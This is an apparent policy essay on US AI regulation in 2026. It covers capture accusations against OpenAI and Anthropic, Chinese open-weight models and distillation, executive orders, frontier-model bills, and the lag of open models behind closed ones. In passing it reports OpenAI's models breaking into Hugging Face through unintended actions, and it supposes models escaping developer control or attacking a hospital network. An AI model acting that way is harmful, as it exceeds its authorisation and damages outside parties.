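Ball, who had left the White House and become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the remark that caused the most trouble. In a long post about K3, he guessed that the administration would eventually realize that its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. It would not need to ban them, because agencies could issue soft law, meaning official guidance without binding force. For example, the Federal Reserve could publish a bulletin warning of possible backdoors, or hidden ways into a system. The warning "needn't be that well justified", he wrote, because banks and other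 regulated companies would back away from the models anyway.

Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture to benefit his new employer. Ball answered that he had made a prediction and did not think "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" was a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball said several departments had already blocked their own employees from using Chinese AI, which sent a message to the companies they regulate. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, attacked Ball personally and said this had happened through a democratic process.

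Ball's original wording gave readers reason to be suspicious. He called the approach the administration's "best strategy" and described a "happy middle ground" in which cloud companies would keep serving Chinese models while more cautious businesses stopped using them. But he also wrote in the same post that models like K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous. He had supported open-weight AI in government, and someone secretly planning to capture a regulator would be unlikely to publish the method under his own name. thezvi, who had read Ball for years, thought the post was just like those Ball wrote before joining OpenAI.

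Critics found stronger support in another part of the post, where Ball, an OpenAI employee, described competition from free models as a problem, though he did not propose a law against it. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, agreed in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that free models reduce what closed laboratories earn, leaving them less to reinvest. He thought this was good for society because it would spread AI more widely and give people more time to prepare.

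On 19 July Sacks broadened the accusation, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" and had "laid their cards on the table". The next day Axios reported that some officials were again working on ways to restrict Chinese models. Its sources described procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on American companies that used the models. This was close to what Ball had predicted.

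### Had the laboratories asked for a ban?

One of Axios's anonymous sources said that leading AI laboratories or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. *The New York Times* later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security (The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*). The *Times* report is better sourced than the Axios claim because the newspaper spoke to more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures.

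Amodei wrote on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". This doesn't necessarily contradict the newspaper, because restrictions on Chinese rivals could mean the chip controls and action against distillation that Anthropic supports openly. It is harder to reconcile with Axios's source, unless the people proposing bans were OpenAI's representatives or the laboratories' unnamed allies. thezvi thought that neither company was driving the White House's plans. He observed that legislators who wrote AI safety bills had tried to limit the harm to open models, whereas the proposed ban would maximise it.

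### The letter and its late signatories

Nvidia and 24 other organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 signatories by about 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on 2 August, and the version of the letter on Microsoft's website listed more than 270 by 3 August.

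OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, after their absence drew attention, leaving Anthropic as the only major laboratory that had not. Sacks wrote that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The investor Bill Gurley said that open weights competed with Anthropic's business strategy.

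The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still support sanctions on Moonshot, as long as it described them as a targeted response to unlawful copying. Many signatories also had commercial reasons to want cheap models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers, and companies such as DoorDash and Uber use AI in their own products. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the *Times* that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and mostly about money.

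### What Anthropic wanted instead

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. In his view, this risk did not depend on whether the weights were public, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He acknowledged that banning Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had "never been my goal".

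| Issue | The letter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Opposed | Opposed, including a ban on American businesses' use of Chinese models |
| Competition | Open weights spread the gains from AI and prevent dependence on one supplier | Agrees, for some uses at least |
| Safety | Outsiders can find faults and develop safeguards | Open weights may make safeguards harder; tests should decide |
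| Distillation | A normal technique; use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying | Supports targeted measures to deter industrial-scale copying |
| Tests before release | Supports evaluation, with protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models |
| Computing | More access for start-ups and researchers | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China |

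Critics replied that Anthropic's measures would restrict open models, even if the company didn't call this a ban. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in his headline that the company wanted to ban "everything that makes them good" (Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The best open models came from Chinese developers, who needed American chips and, according to Anthropic, had learned from American models. If the US government cut off access to both, American users would have fewer good models to download.

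Mandatory testing could have a similar effect. Under Anthropic's June proposal, the government could block a model that failed its tests, and open models would probably fail more often. Amodei later called open models "without dangerous capabilities" a public good, in Axios's paraphrase. Scott Alexander found this statement ambiguous about what should happen once open models have such capabilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he noted that the industry expected them to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

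Anthropic's best answer is that none of the measures targets publication itself. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow a Chinese developer that kept its model closed just as much as one that published the weights. American open-weight developers could still buy chips and publish, and they would face less Chinese competition. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt from testing. Amodei also did not prejudge the results, citing research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open weights safer. He had argued for chip controls well before K3 gave Anthropic a new reason to want them.

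This answers the claim that Anthropic was asking for a ban under another name. But the practical effect on people who rely on Chinese models remains, and whoever writes the test still decides the most important question, how much danger it should tolerate. A strict standard could keep all open models behind the frontier, and Anthropic would profit from that even if the standard were right.

The Next Web pointed to an awkward precedent from June, when the government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic objected that other companies' models offered the same ability. Supporters of open weights made much the same argument against restricting Chinese models. But Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it could still monitor and withdraw, which is different from publishing a model's weights. The Next Web called this position coherent and "extremely convenient".

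### The accusations of theft

American complaints about distillation began before Kimi K3. When R1 came out, Sacks himself said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. This helps explain why Anthropic says it often can't identify such accounts until much of the copying is over.

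The government adopted the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*) and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights" (TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*).

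On 22 July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3, and that it had used a platform designed to evade detection and accessed restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations the same day. Both officials also defended open models. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation, in a post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

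On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It listed the American models each company had targeted and how the companies had disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (CyberScoop). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

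Distillation is common in AI development, so the dispute is partly about which kinds count as theft. According to Axios, the administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation but objected to large operations that used fraudulent accounts, evaded detection or broke American companies' terms.

Some American observers doubted that copying explained Moonshot's success. Lambert thought it had contributed relatively little to K3. Ball wrote that distillation could not explain K3's performance, and his opinion is more credible because his employer would have benefited from the opposite conclusion. Masnick doubted the specific claim about Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched only five weeks before K3's debut and then disabled for nearly three of those weeks. Such a short period of availability makes extensive copying of Fable harder, but Moonshot could still have done some late fine-tuning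 on Fable's answers, and it could have used older Claude models earlier.

Even if every allegation is true, the misconduct consists of opening fraudulent accounts and obtaining restricted chips, which is separate from publishing the weights afterwards. Supporters of open models therefore feared that broad remedies could also penalize everyone who innocently used the published weights. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, had based a product on a Moonshot model, according to Connecticut Public (2026). The Atlantic Council asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or one that a company ran on its own servers.

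In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argued that the usual legal tools fit the problem badly. An Entity List designation restricts what Americans may supply to a company but does not stop them from downloading its free files. A presidential ban on the files under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts had relied on to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout warned that a ban would give a few American companies "a legally protected moat". He wanted the laboratories to police access to their own models, because they can see suspicious accounts and payments long before a regulator can.

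Laboratories could police their accounts better without restricting open models, which is a great advantage. This may not be enough, since thousands of small accounts are hard to tell from ordinary customers, and Anthropic says no single company can solve the problem. Governments could help by sharing information about the accounts or punishing the people who run them, without restricting anyone's use of the finished model.

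### From a ban to slower pressure

Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating options that, according to the *Times*, included sanctions, a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration shelved these ideas and turned to making American models more competitive. Its plan for voluntary safety reviews left out open models entirely (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

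If OpenAI and Anthropic had been trying to have their open competitors banned, they had so far lost to a coalition that included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. But *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported on 28 August that the administration was still considering a ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese model developers on the Entity List over distillation. It described instead a combination of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models. As one technical defence, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, a technique that had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning.

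In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. These measures delayed releases including Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expected the interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

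Critics of Anthropic's statement had predicted this result in July. The government and the laboratories were acting on two of the statement's three proposals, and people who depended on Chinese open models faced a longer wait for new ones, although nobody had banned anything. The same pressure would also slow the development of closed Chinese models, which was Amodei's stated purpose.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) revived OpenAI's comparison with Huawei in a joint report on 20 November. Small American telephone companies had kept buying Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The comparison is imperfect because a company can replace a downloaded model more easily than a network of radio masts. But the committee warned that Chinese models might behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that much of their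 use in the American economy was hard to track.

The committee found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted, and recommended building one. If American developers built one, businesses could give up Chinese models without a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic would then face free competitors that nobody could exclude as foreign.

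## Whom do the US rules and bills of 2026 bind?

The first American AI restrictions of 2026 fell on the leading laboratories. Export controls led Anthropic to switch off its best models for nearly three weeks, OpenAI held back a launch at the government's request, and officials reportedly left open-weight models out of the review system they set up that summer. The bills now before Congress would also mainly bind a handful of large developers. This counts against the accusation that the laboratories have been winning themselves a regulatory moat, since a moat would burden their rivals most. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the review system is secret and officials who can delay one company's model can also favour another's.

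### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability changed the debate in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) notes that the White House had spent the previous months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. By May the White House had drafted an order asking developers to give the government 90 days' access to their most capable models before release, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI reportedly favoured the plan, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg warned that it would damage the economy (Miami Herald). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

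This division partly fits the accusation, since a seller of closed models wanted vetting and the head of Meta, long the leading American open-weight developer, resisted it. But Musk's xAI sells closed models too, and the plan would have delayed OpenAI's products. The order Trump signed on 2 June also gave the opponents much of what they wanted, cutting the review period to 30 days and making the review voluntary.

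*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of hacking ability rather than a compute threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building will qualify, but cannot work this out itself, as it could by counting FLOP under a compute threshold. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order does not mention open weights, so an open-weight model with enough hacking ability could in principle have been covered.

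Agencies had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners. Because this first release would be limited, the general public might wait longer than 30 days. Under its final clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* therefore describes the order as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

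The clause limits only what that section of the order authorises and does not affect any powers that agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court against the government.

### What happened to Fable and GPT-5.6

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to impose the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers. Nearly three weeks passed before the controls ended and customers regained access to the models. Bullock criticised the controls as improvised, legally doubtful and imposed without due process for the company.

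Export controls are a poor way to restrain open-weight developers, since American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. Anthropic was vulnerable because it kept its models on servers it controlled and could cut customers off. The ability to withdraw a model is a closed developer's best argument on safety, but it also makes it easier for a government to stop the developer's business.

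OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying officials had asked for a limited start. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

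OpenAI waited 12 days from preview to approval, far less than the 11 months a new drug typically spends in review. Even so, a delay hurts a closed developer more when free models are improving quickly. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 eight days after OpenAI got its approval, without needing the US government's permission.

### The August framework

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp and colleagues anonymously that it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The text was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether a participating developer could still share its models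 with foreign governments.

If the reports are right, the exemption is hard to reconcile with the moat theory. The framework delays the dominant companies and lets competitors that offer free models publish when they like, rather than raising those competitors' costs. The laboratories may have hoped for something else, but a company that had captured the policy would be unlikely to choose this framework.

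The exemption is harder to defend as a safety measure. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that open models did not yet match the top American ones, which is a reasonable argument for examining the American ones first. But by October, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had put under export controls four months earlier. A review system created because of hacking risks would miss hacking ability in open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

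An American developer of open models could take part by giving officials its weights for 30 days before publishing them, just as a closed developer can give them access, and by giving selected defenders an early copy. But Chinese developers, who publish the most capable open models, have little reason to volunteer.

### Is it licensing?

The framework is voluntary on paper, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's actions together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. The government declared its reviews voluntary, then removed one company's models from the market, and two weeks later asked a competitor to limit a launch. After that, the think tank argues, no developer could assume it was free to refuse a White House request.

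The Center argues persuasively that companies were under pressure, but OpenAI's conduct is weaker evidence of this than the Center suggests. OpenAI had reportedly favoured stricter vetting in May, so it may have cooperated in June because it agreed. The Center also accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

In some ways this arrangement is worse for companies than a formal licence, because a licensing law would normally state what an applicant has to show, how long the agency may take and where to appeal. A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework give companies much less certainty. The Center wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, including an open-weight one, provided the executive discloses its decision and courts can review it. Congress might also be able to overturn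 the decision.

### Approval as a favour

A secret approval system could create a different kind of moat from the one critics described in 2023. Officials could create it by approving a friendly company's model in days and keeping a less friendly company's model waiting for months, even if the system cost little and its rules didn't mention open models or start-ups.

The Center warns that officials could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president or his family had invested. They could also choose the "trusted partners" for political reasons, since nobody outside would know. In the Center's example, the Republican National Committee gets early access to the latest models before an election and its Democratic counterpart does not.

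Since February, the Defense Department had already been fighting Anthropic over the terms for supplying AI for classified systems, and the government had gone to court to defend labelling the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work soon after the government moved against Anthropic. The dispute does not prove that the export controls were a punishment, because Mythos had raised real security concerns. But a company in Anthropic's position cannot rule that out, and outsiders cannot check because of the secrecy.

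Favouritism would not protect the leading laboratories as a group. In June it would have hurt Anthropic, the company that critics most often accuse of capture, and helped its largest rival. It would give every developer a reason to spend money on gaining influence in Washington, and the biggest have the most to spend. If officials later ended the exemption for open models, a small company that wanted to publish weights would probably have the least influence there.

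### Amodei's aviation model

In the month that the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Amodei, was asking for the government to have a legal power to do something similar. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained why Anthropic had changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws. He thought Mythos had shown that the risks had arrived and that binding rules were now justified.

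Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to submit them to a qualified third party, which would test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government had authorised and inspected. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of these areas. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report incidents promptly. Amodei asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but didn't say what they should be.

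Critics such as Sacks called Amodei's proposal capture. It was close to what Altman had requested in 2023, and it came from a company with the money and staff to pass the tests. Aviation offers support for both sides. Stigler's example of capture was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out for decades. But the Board decided whether the market needed another airline, while the FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe. Amodei's proposal was much closer to the FAA model because it limited the blocking power to four dangers. On the other hand, Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. The cost of designing a jet is a large part of the reason, as development costs would be for frontier models, but certification does not make entry any easier.

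The essay does not discuss open-weight models, and two of its proposals suit them badly. Amodei wrote that the authorities should be able to block or reverse a release, but a release cannot be reversed once other people have copies of the weights. He also wanted every developer of advanced models to protect its weights from theft, which would require an exception for weights the developer intends to release.

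Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he warned that detailed rules could lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements of little importance. Anthropic can absorb that wasted effort more easily than a smaller developer just above the threshold.

### The draft Anthropic took to Congress

In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It gave the government less power than readers of the June essay might have expected. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped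 its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Laboratories could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

The loudest objections came from people who wanted stricter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won. Anthropic said the bill represented proposals it had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to revise the text after safety advocates said they were "viscerally angry".

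This draft would have been little use to a company that wanted to use safety law against open models. Officials would struggle to show that publishing weights created an imminent risk of a particular disaster, since months might pass before anyone misused them. The draft is better evidence for the kind of capture that Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about, in which companies get weak rules. It would have made it hard for officials to issue the sort of order that had shut down Fable, whether against Anthropic or its competitors.

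### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier models, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This reverses the approach of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. In the summer, Bullock judged that draft harmful on balance because it overrode so many stronger state laws.

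| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval before every release of an advanced model | Commerce Secretary can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
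| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Full licensing | Binding standards, liability and limits on the pace of development |

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest provisions for sparing small companies. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original version on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, reports that coverage began at 10^26 FLOP and that a further tier applied to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in development spending. According to a release from Obernolte's office, the spending test lets smaller innovators avoid red tape. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill covered only a "handful of companies" and no start-ups (Capitol Releases).

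A threshold based on development spending is harder to cross by accident than one based on compute, because falling chip prices alone do not push anyone over it. It would cover Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and any equally rich company that publishes weights, such as Meta. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* provides for oversight of frontier AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", but an American regulator has few means of making Chinese developers submit to an audit before they post model weights online.

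MONITOR comes closest to what critics of the laboratories fear, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff said he wanted to bind companies that would not bind themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require them at every company. He was also glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", the kind of agreement that makes Sacks suspicious.

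The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. According to Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also carry civil penalties, and states could go further. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

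Hashim and Irwin describe no exemption for open weights in any of the bills. Testing before release would work much as it does for a closed model. After release, however, an emergency order can stop a company from serving a model but cannot reach copies on other people's machines. The "kill switch" that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October he supported for models that "go rogue" would have the same limit (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

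Liability under SAFE raises a question that SB 1047 never settled. If a stranger downloads a model, retrains it and gives it new tools, and the model then breaks into a hospital's network, is that an unintended action of the original developer's model? If the final text holds the original developer responsible, SAFE could deter open release more than MONITOR's licence would, because a licensed developer at least knows its legal position on the day of publication. Legislators could avoid this by making whoever runs or substantially modifies the model responsible.

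None of these bills binds anyone yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two safety bills quickly (Lau, Frame et al., *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the bills pass, but SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and Trump could veto any of them.

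Independent groups have asked for much the same measures as the stricter bills contain. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others called for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules (ARI, 2026). These organisations sell no models and are "Baptists" in Yandle's sense. They wanted stricter rules than Anthropic's own draft offered.

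### Auditors by 31 December

The White House has gone further without Congress. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that the Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Executive Order 14409 did not require this.

The direct cost again falls on the frontier companies. How well the audits work will depend on the auditors' access. OpenAI tightly restricted access when outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The audits could also affect competition. If only a few organisations can audit a frontier model, the richest developers may reserve most of the auditors' time, and a smaller company that reaches the frontier next year could wait longer or pay more. This would matter less to a developer that publishes its weights, since any auditor can download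 them.

### Slowing down together

In September, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and warned of existential risk, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September, leading executives signed an accord on frontier safety with Trump, who had called such warnings a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau and colleagues). The laboratories also want an exemption from competition law to cooperate against security threats.

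Competition law is an obstacle because agreeing with rivals to produce less, or to release products later, is what cartels do. Good intentions are not a general excuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting its argument that cheap engineering would be dangerous.

An invented example shows why it is hard to tell whether laboratories want a pause for safety or for profit. Two laboratories each earn $20 billion a year and spend $15 billion on training, for a profit of $5 billion. If both cut training to $7 billion, neither falls behind, customers stay where they are, and each makes $13 billion. If only one cuts back, it loses half its customers to its rival. Its revenue falls to $10 billion and its profit to $3 billion, while the rival earns $30 billion and makes $15 billion. Neither will slow down alone,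 and each would be tempted to cheat on a joint promise, so both want an agreement they can enforce, whether they fear the technology or just want to spend less on training.

Andreessen predicted in 2023 that safety rules would create a cartel of approved suppliers. An antitrust exemption fits that description better than anything Altman asked for at the time, since it would let the suppliers deal with one another directly. Companies allowed to discuss suspicious accounts and stolen outputs for security might also discuss which customers to refuse, when to release the next model, or how to treat businesses that build on Chinese weights.

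The reply is that an exemption can be narrow, letting laboratories share reports of attacks, signs of fraudulent accounts and testing methods without discussing prices or release dates. US competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could properly exchange information about cyber threats, so some of this sharing may not need an exemption. A narrow exemption could also expire after a few years and require the companies to show officials what they had shared. An exemption that let laboratories agree on the pace of development would be much harder to justify.

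Any agreement that leaves out open-weight developers would also work poorly as a cartel. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down while Moonshot and others did not, their lead would shrink and customers would have a free alternative sooner. As long as the pause binds only the companies that promised it, it is evidence of their sincerity because it would hurt their business. But it also gives them a strong reason to want everyone else under the same limit, whether for safety or for profit.

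The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use for development. Giving the government this decision answers the charge of a private cartel, but the form of the limit would still affect competition. If companies could at most triple their training computing power each year, a challenger with a tenth of the leader's computing power would stay at a tenth as long as both grew at the maximum rate. A ceiling on total computing power would hold back the leader and let the challenger catch up.

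## How far behind closed models are open ones?

Whether a limit on the leading companies would let others catch up depends on how far behind the others are. On most broad tests in 2026, the best open-weight model did about as well as the best closed model of three to seven months earlier. The lag was longer on tests whose questions developers could not see in advance.

### Counting the months

An open model's capability lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model followed, so the lag grew daily, reaching 93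 days on 3 December. Lags measured on release day are therefore usually shorter than averages over time.

The score gap is separate from the lag. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. When a closed developer releases a much better model, the score gap jumps that day, but the lag does not, because the open model still matches the same older closed model. Headlines in the same week can therefore describe the gap as widening or steady, depending on which measure they use.

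### Epoch AI's series

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for some weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

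For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by four months on average, with a gap of 8 points and an interval of 7 to 11 points. It called this gap slightly larger than before, but four months is well inside the earlier interval, so the lag may not have grown.

Scores Epoch AI collected up to August 2026 allow a newer calculation. Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced on 16 July, scored 157.3. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. A score at the bottom of that interval would put K3 level with a model from December 2025, seven months behind. A score at the top would put it ahead of every closed model released before late April, less than three months behind. That is a wide range for one model on one index, even with the closed models' scores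 treated as exact.

### Four months or seven?

A gap of 8 points and a lag of four months imply progress of 24 points a year. But by Epoch's own trend, the best score has risen by only 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take nearly seven months (8/14 × 12). Epoch compared the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

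Much of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Epoch refits the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it does better in at least 5% of the refits. An open model can therefore count as level even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

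The frontier also moved faster than its trend during that period. In Epoch's September figures, the record rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 161.7 in late April 2026, or about 18 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes a little over five months.

Progress also comes in jumps, so any conversion is rough. Anthropic's score on Epoch's index rose 8 points in about ten weeks, from 166 for Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) to 174 for Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

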